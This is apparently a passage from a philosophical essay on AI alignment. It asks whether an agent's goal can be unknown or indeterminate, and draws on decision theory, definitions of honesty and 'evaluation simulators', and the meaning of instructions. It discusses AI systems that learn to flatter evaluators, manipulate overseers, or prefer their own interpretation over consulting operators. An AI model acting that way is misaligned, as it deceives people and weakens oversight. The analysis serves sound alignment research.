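They could first try the agent on levels with coins in new places, at a cost of 1. Assume that this test is conclusive, meaning that the agent always does in use what it did in the test. If they release the agent only when it passes, the expected value is

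0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − 1 = 8.5

The test would be worth running if it reduced the payoff by less than 5. Real tests are less reliable, but even if one in five right-runners passed, testing first would still be worth 7.5.

If the developers became convinced that no fact settles what the agent's goal is, the test would be worth just as much to them as before, because the payoffs depend only on what the agent does.

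The philosopher's argument might still matter indirectly. If the developers were 95% confident only because they thought the agent wanted coins, they may now be less confident. If their confidence is *p*, releasing at once is worth 110*p* − 100 and testing first is worth 10*p* − 1. Testing first is the best option when *p* is between 10% and 99%. At 80%, releasing at once is worth −12 and testing first is worth 7. Moderate doubt about goals therefore doesn't change the advice to test first, and it makes the test more valuable.

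### When the payoffs depend on content

A company could also care about an agent's goal for its own sake. Suppose it has sworn to release only agents that want coins, and it counts a broken oath as a loss of 100 whatever the agent does. If the candidate goals lead to the same behavior, no behavioral test will show whether releasing the agent would break the oath. A company that thinks there is a hidden fact about which goal the agent has can still weigh the possibilities by their probabilities. It is less clear what the company should do if there is no such fact.

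The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, studies a choice of this kind. A man called Alpha enters a machine that changes people radically, and a man called Omega comes out. No fact settles whether Omega is Alpha. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him a deal in which he pays $100 now and Omega receives thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, and would otherwise spend the money on a party. Williams gives the outcomes these values:

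| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But Williams doesn't treat indeterminate survival as a 50% chance of survival. He uses "sharpening" for each acceptable way of settling whether Alpha survives. Under a rule called Caprice, Alpha may do anything that is best on at least one sharpening, so he may invest or reject. Under a further rule, Randomize, he must choose at random, with chances that match the share of sharpenings favoring each act. Williams wants to show how such inconstant behavior could be rational, but he doesn't claim to have proved that people should choose this way.

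The rules do not allow compromises. Williams imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death. Doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If they merely don't know whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment may be a sensible hedge. But if no fact settles whether the patient is alive, the rules forbid the cheap treatment, because it is not the best option for a living patient or for a dead one.

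The company with the oath would face the same problem if it could also release its agent to a few customers:

| | Agent wants coins | Agent wants the right-hand end | Expected value at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Restricted release | +8 | −20 | 6.6 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company should choose the restricted release if it doesn't know what the agent wants, but if there is no fact about what the agent wants, Williams's rules forbid that release and require an arbitrary choice between the other two. If 95% of the sharpenings favored coins, Randomize would give the full release a 95% chance.

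Few safety engineers would welcome this advice, and philosophers dispute the theory behind it. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* raises objections to that theory and proposes alternatives. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams compares three kinds of view about how to choose an action when it is indeterminate what a person morally ought to do.

The company can also avoid the problem by replacing its oath with a promise about what its agents will do, whereas Alpha can hardly stop caring whether he survives. This supports the deflationist. Cases are harder when developers have a good reason to care about content and can't simply reword a promise.

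### Honest answers

Honesty is probably the best example, because an honest system reports what it believes, and a belief has content. Friedl and colleagues define honesty exactly, using the example of a weather agent that is asked about sunshine no instrument recorded. They distinguish a model of how the weather really works from a model that represents the agent's beliefs. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model, given what the agent has observed. If that model gives sunshine a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20%, the honest answer is "sunshine". That answer is truthful only if the sun was shining.

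An agent can be honest without being truthful. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time can make an honest call that is false. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests that developers could get honest agents by rewarding true answers.

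The difficulty is what they call goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives, *U* and *U′*, if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training:

best policies for *U* under σ = best policies for *U′* under σ, for every training distribution σ

Suppose developers train an agent to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that are all accurate. An agent that predicts whether the code is correct earns the same reward as one that predicts what the engineer would say. But when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first agent calls the code faulty and the second calls it correct. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator.

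They prove two results about evaluation simulators. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The second result, the impossibility theorem, covers only "indifferent" strategies, although the paper's abstract presents it as covering every strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior. A behavior-only strategy could have an inductive bias toward honest agents, and then it would not be indifferent. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a training method that reliably favors honesty for some reason other than the feedback.

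The theorem concerns underdetermination, but indeterminacy becomes relevant through an assumption behind it. Friedl and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent has a definite model of the world, that this model contains the same variables as the developers' model, and that each question clearly refers to one of those variables. They acknowledge that without shared variables it may be hard even to define honesty.

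The alien contents that Cappelen and Dever describe would violate this assumption. Suppose the weather agent tracks a mixture of temperature, wind and time of day, and nothing in its network corresponds to sunshine. If asked whether the sun was shining, the agent may print "yes", but it has no most probable value for sunshine to report, so its answer is neither honest nor dishonest on the definition above.

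A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Friedl and colleagues use, gives one reason to expect capable agents to have definite models. Roughly, an agent that adapts optimally to every change in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. However, the theorem takes the agent's utility function as given. In the delivery robot example, the same behavior can fit different pairs of goals and beliefs, so anyone using the theorem to establish what the robot believes has to assume a goal first. If the robot's goal is unfixed, its beliefs may be unfixed too.

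A deflationist can replace honesty with a standard for behavior, which requires the system's answers to be true and not to harm people who rely on them. This is enough when someone can check the answers. It gives developers much less guidance on questions they can't check, which are the main reason for wanting an honest system. It also doesn't distinguish a referee who makes wrong calls because his linesmen are unreliable from one who makes them because he takes bribes, although the first needs better information and the second needs different motives.

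A standard for mechanisms, which preserves more of the original idea, could require that the internal state behind a system's answer also guide its other actions. Suppose a control system routes oil around a valve as if the valve were closed, but tells its operators that the valve is open. Developers can find the states behind the routing and the report, then retrain the system until they agree. They need to read the sentence about the valve in its ordinary sense, but they do not need a full theory of what the states mean. The standard does not help with a system that only answers questions, because there are no other actions to compare with its answers. If a system has several states that guide different actions, the standard also does not specify which of them the answer should match.

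The distinction affects what developers should do about sunshine. If the agent has a hidden belief about it, developers should look for ways to reveal that belief. If the agent has none, neither better questions nor penalties for lying will produce an honest answer. Developers would have to either train the agent to keep track of sunshine before asking about it, or stop asking.

### Instructions that nobody finished

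CoinRun's reward is code that gives a definite result in every level the game can generate, including levels its designers never imagined, but no such code defines the instruction "be helpful." Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to write messages that will persuade her brother to lend her money. A frank request is clearly acceptable and threats clearly are not, but the people who wrote the instruction may never have formed a view about the messages in between. Developers could know exactly which message the assistant will write and still have no answer to whether it is the kind of help they asked for.

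Carlsmith discusses such cases in a later essay in his series on alignment. He compares applying a concept to unfamiliar cases with a network's generalization beyond its training data. His example is whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments. He argues that there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to this question, but that people still care how someone extends them. Their preferred way is probably complicated, specific to human beings and poorly understood. He therefore wants AI systems to reason about new cases as humans would, not just correctly by some neutral standard.

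This problem differs from the one in the release example, where the developers knew what each behavior was worth. They have not settled that for the messages to the brother, and testing the assistant will not settle it. If the people who wrote the instruction had an intention, it makes sense to ask them what it was. If they had none, someone has to decide what each behavior is worth.

The deflationist can say that helpful behavior is whatever the developers would approve of if they saw it. Carlsmith gives several reasons to think such a standard will often be good enough. The stakes tend to fall as cases become stranger. For example, it may not matter much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer counts as alive. The most dangerous behavior, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, is easy to recognize as bad. A system that is unsure can often ask. A system with a slightly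 inhuman concept of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", may still be honest enough in the cases that matter.

But people's approval of a borderline case can depend on what they have already approved. Williams illustrates this with 99 color patches that run from nearly red to nearly orange and 100 equally good places to draw the line between red and not red. On his model, a person who sees only patch 91 has a 9% chance of calling it red. If she has already called the first 90 patches red, only 10 of the lines remain possible. Patch 91 is on the red side of 9 of them, so her chance of calling it red is now 90%. Williams warns that the model may not predict real judgments accurately.

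If developers judge persuasive messages in a similar way, they may approve a message after a long series of slightly milder ones but reject the same message if they see it first. The assistant then has no single pattern of approval to learn. The deflationist could specify the order in which developers see the messages, but she would be choosing a standard rather than discovering one.

Manipulation, the case that most concerns Carlsmith, makes the problem worse. He expects advanced systems to be able to manipulate people even while helping with alignment research. Developers can't safely define manipulation as influence they would disapprove of, because a manipulative system could change what they disapprove of. Having the system ask them about a borderline case may not help either, since its wording of the question could itself be manipulative.

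### Systems that interpret their own goals

A goal's content can affect behavior more directly if the system reasons about what the goal means and acts on its conclusion. For example, a language model told to be helpful might consider what helpfulness requires before it writes to the brother.

Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity* would give systems a large role in such interpretation. Demski's main example is language learning. People hear sentences with mistakes and learn rules with exceptions, but they still acquire a sense of correct usage. An AI system would similarly treat all human feedback as fallible and learn both to interpret it and to get better at interpreting it. In a review of the agenda on the Alignment Forum, Jérémy describes normativity as a different target from learning human values or imitating people.

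The deflationist will answer that reasoning about a goal is just more computation, and that the weights, the situation and any random draws determine its result, as they determine the rest of the system's behavior. To predict what the system will do, developers need to know which interpretation it will adopt, not which is correct. This is right, but when a goal has a clear meaning and the system is good at working it out, developers can predict its conclusion by working out the meaning themselves. They can't do this when the goal has no settled meaning, so they have to study how the system responds to arguments, including ones nobody has made yet.

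The system might also conclude that its own goal is indeterminate, and what it does next would depend on its theory of how to act in such cases. Williams's theory could make it difficult to supervise. In an objection that Williams attributes to Adam Elga, the broker offers Alpha a small payment, worth 1, to wait five minutes before choosing. Alpha seems to have nothing to lose by accepting. But he expects to choose at random later, with equal chances, so the value of waiting is

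if Alpha is Omega: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56

if Alpha is not Omega: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94

Investing at once is worth 100 on the first sharpening, and rejecting at once is worth −90 on the second, so waiting is not the best option on either, and the rules appear to forbid it. Williams agrees that this would be the wrong result and suggests several repairs. In the most ambitious, Alpha makes up his mind about who Omega is when he chooses, and assumes that his later choice will be rational. On each sharpening, he then expects to choose later what that sharpening recommends, so waiting is the best option.

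The repairs don't cover a similar case in which Alpha can accept the same payment for letting a coin toss decide. The values are again 56 and −94, and Williams accepts that Alpha should refuse. On his theory, Alpha should make the arbitrary choice himself.

Williams was writing about people, but the result would be worrying in an AI system. If the system can't predict how its operator will rule on an unclear instruction, asking the operator looks much like tossing a coin, so a system that followed Williams's rules might prefer its own arbitrary interpretation. Developers could avoid this by training it to treat the operator's ruling as deciding what the instruction means, rather than as a possibly wrong guess about a meaning the instruction already has. Even a deflationist has reason to care, because what a system believes about indeterminacy can change what it does.

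### Finding a goal or supplying one

Developers who are unsure about an agent's goal can try to find out what it is, or they can train the agent to have the goal they want. Suppose that, in the release example, retraining on levels with scattered coins costs 2 and is certain to produce an agent that collects them. Retraining at once is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Testing first, and retraining only if the agent fails, is worth

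0.95 × (10 − 1) + 0.05 × (10 − 1 − 2) = 8.9

Testing first is better if the test costs less than 1.9. If the test costs more, the developers should retrain the agent without finding out what it would have done.

Developers gain nothing by testing between candidate goals that predict the same result in every possible test. If several explanations of a network remain for this reason, developers can leave the question open when only behavior matters. When the goal's content also matters, they need to add something that settles it. They can train the weather agent to track sunshine and to use the same internal state when it answers questions about sunshine. They can also write down how "be helpful" applies to messages that pressure a relative.

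Writing down a rule settles what the developers want, but not what the system has learned. They still have to test whether the system follows the rule in new situations, and they will eventually have to apply the rule's wording to a case that nobody considered.

Developers also have to apply their decisions consistently. In another of Williams's examples, Alpha accepts the broker's deal and later gets a chance to cancel it for a partial refund. Each choice may be reasonable on some sharpening, but together they lose money on every sharpening. Similarly, if developers settle an unclear case one way in one round of training and the other way in the next, they may end up with a system that follows neither decision.

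It is usually safer to start by assuming that an agent's goal is unknown rather than unfixed. In the release example, developers who skip the test because they wrongly decide there is nothing to find reduce the expected value from 8.5 to 4.5, while developers who test for a difference that doesn't exist lose only 1. Starting with this assumption can be less safe for an instruction such as "be helpful". If developers keep looking for an intention they never had, the assistant will meanwhile handle unclear cases in whatever way its training happened to produce.
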